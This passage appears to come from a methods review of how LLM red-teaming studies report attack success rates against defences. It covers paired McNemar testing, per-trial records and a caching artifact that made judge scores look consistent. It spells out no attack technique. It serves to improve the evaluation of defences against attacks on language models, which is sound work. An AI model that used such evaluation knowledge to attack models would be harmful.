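*PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a reporting framework for literature reviews that use AI, treats counts and percentages as descriptive unless the text names a statistical test. A descriptive result covers only the trials that were run.

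Li and colleagues apply a similar rule to most of their results. They say that their main tables show point estimates without intervals, and they don't call any difference significant without a test. For anyone who wants to test these differences, they specify an exact McNemar test with Holm's correction. They ran the experiment on the defence's components once, with one random seed, so they don't claim that its results would hold across seeds. They also don't pool success rates across benchmarks that define success differently.

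Their abstract is less careful. It reports that the defence had the strictly lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons, which readers will take as evidence that it is better. But some of those wins are tiny. In one, attacks succeeded 7.14% of the time against the defence and 14.29% against the next-best methods, apparently 3 and 6 successes in 42 trials. Whichever trials those successes fell on, an exact McNemar test could not give a p-value below 0.25.

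Nguyen and colleagues also state that they have not shown their differences to be statistically significant. Such statements are honest and prevent some misreadings, but both teams ran their methods on the same cases and could have run paired tests with almost no extra work. A disclaimer makes more sense when the data can't support a test, as when a team tries a handful of prompts to see whether a failure is possible.

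### A record of every trial

Published rates don't show which prompts succeeded, even when they come with counts. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* points out that readers therefore can't work out how far the successes of different attack variants overlap. They also can't run a paired test or estimate the correlation between repeated runs. A file with one row per trial makes all three possible. Each row needs the prompt's identifier, the arm, the model version, the attempt number, the judge's verdict and the reason for any missing result. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the identifiers are enough for the statistics.

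The file should also contain the identifier that the provider attaches to each response. Anand asked judges to score the same answers several times and at first found that 99.8% of the repeated scores were byte-identical. A service between the researcher and the models had stored the first reply and sent it again. Without the response identifiers, which showed that the repeated scores were copies, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.
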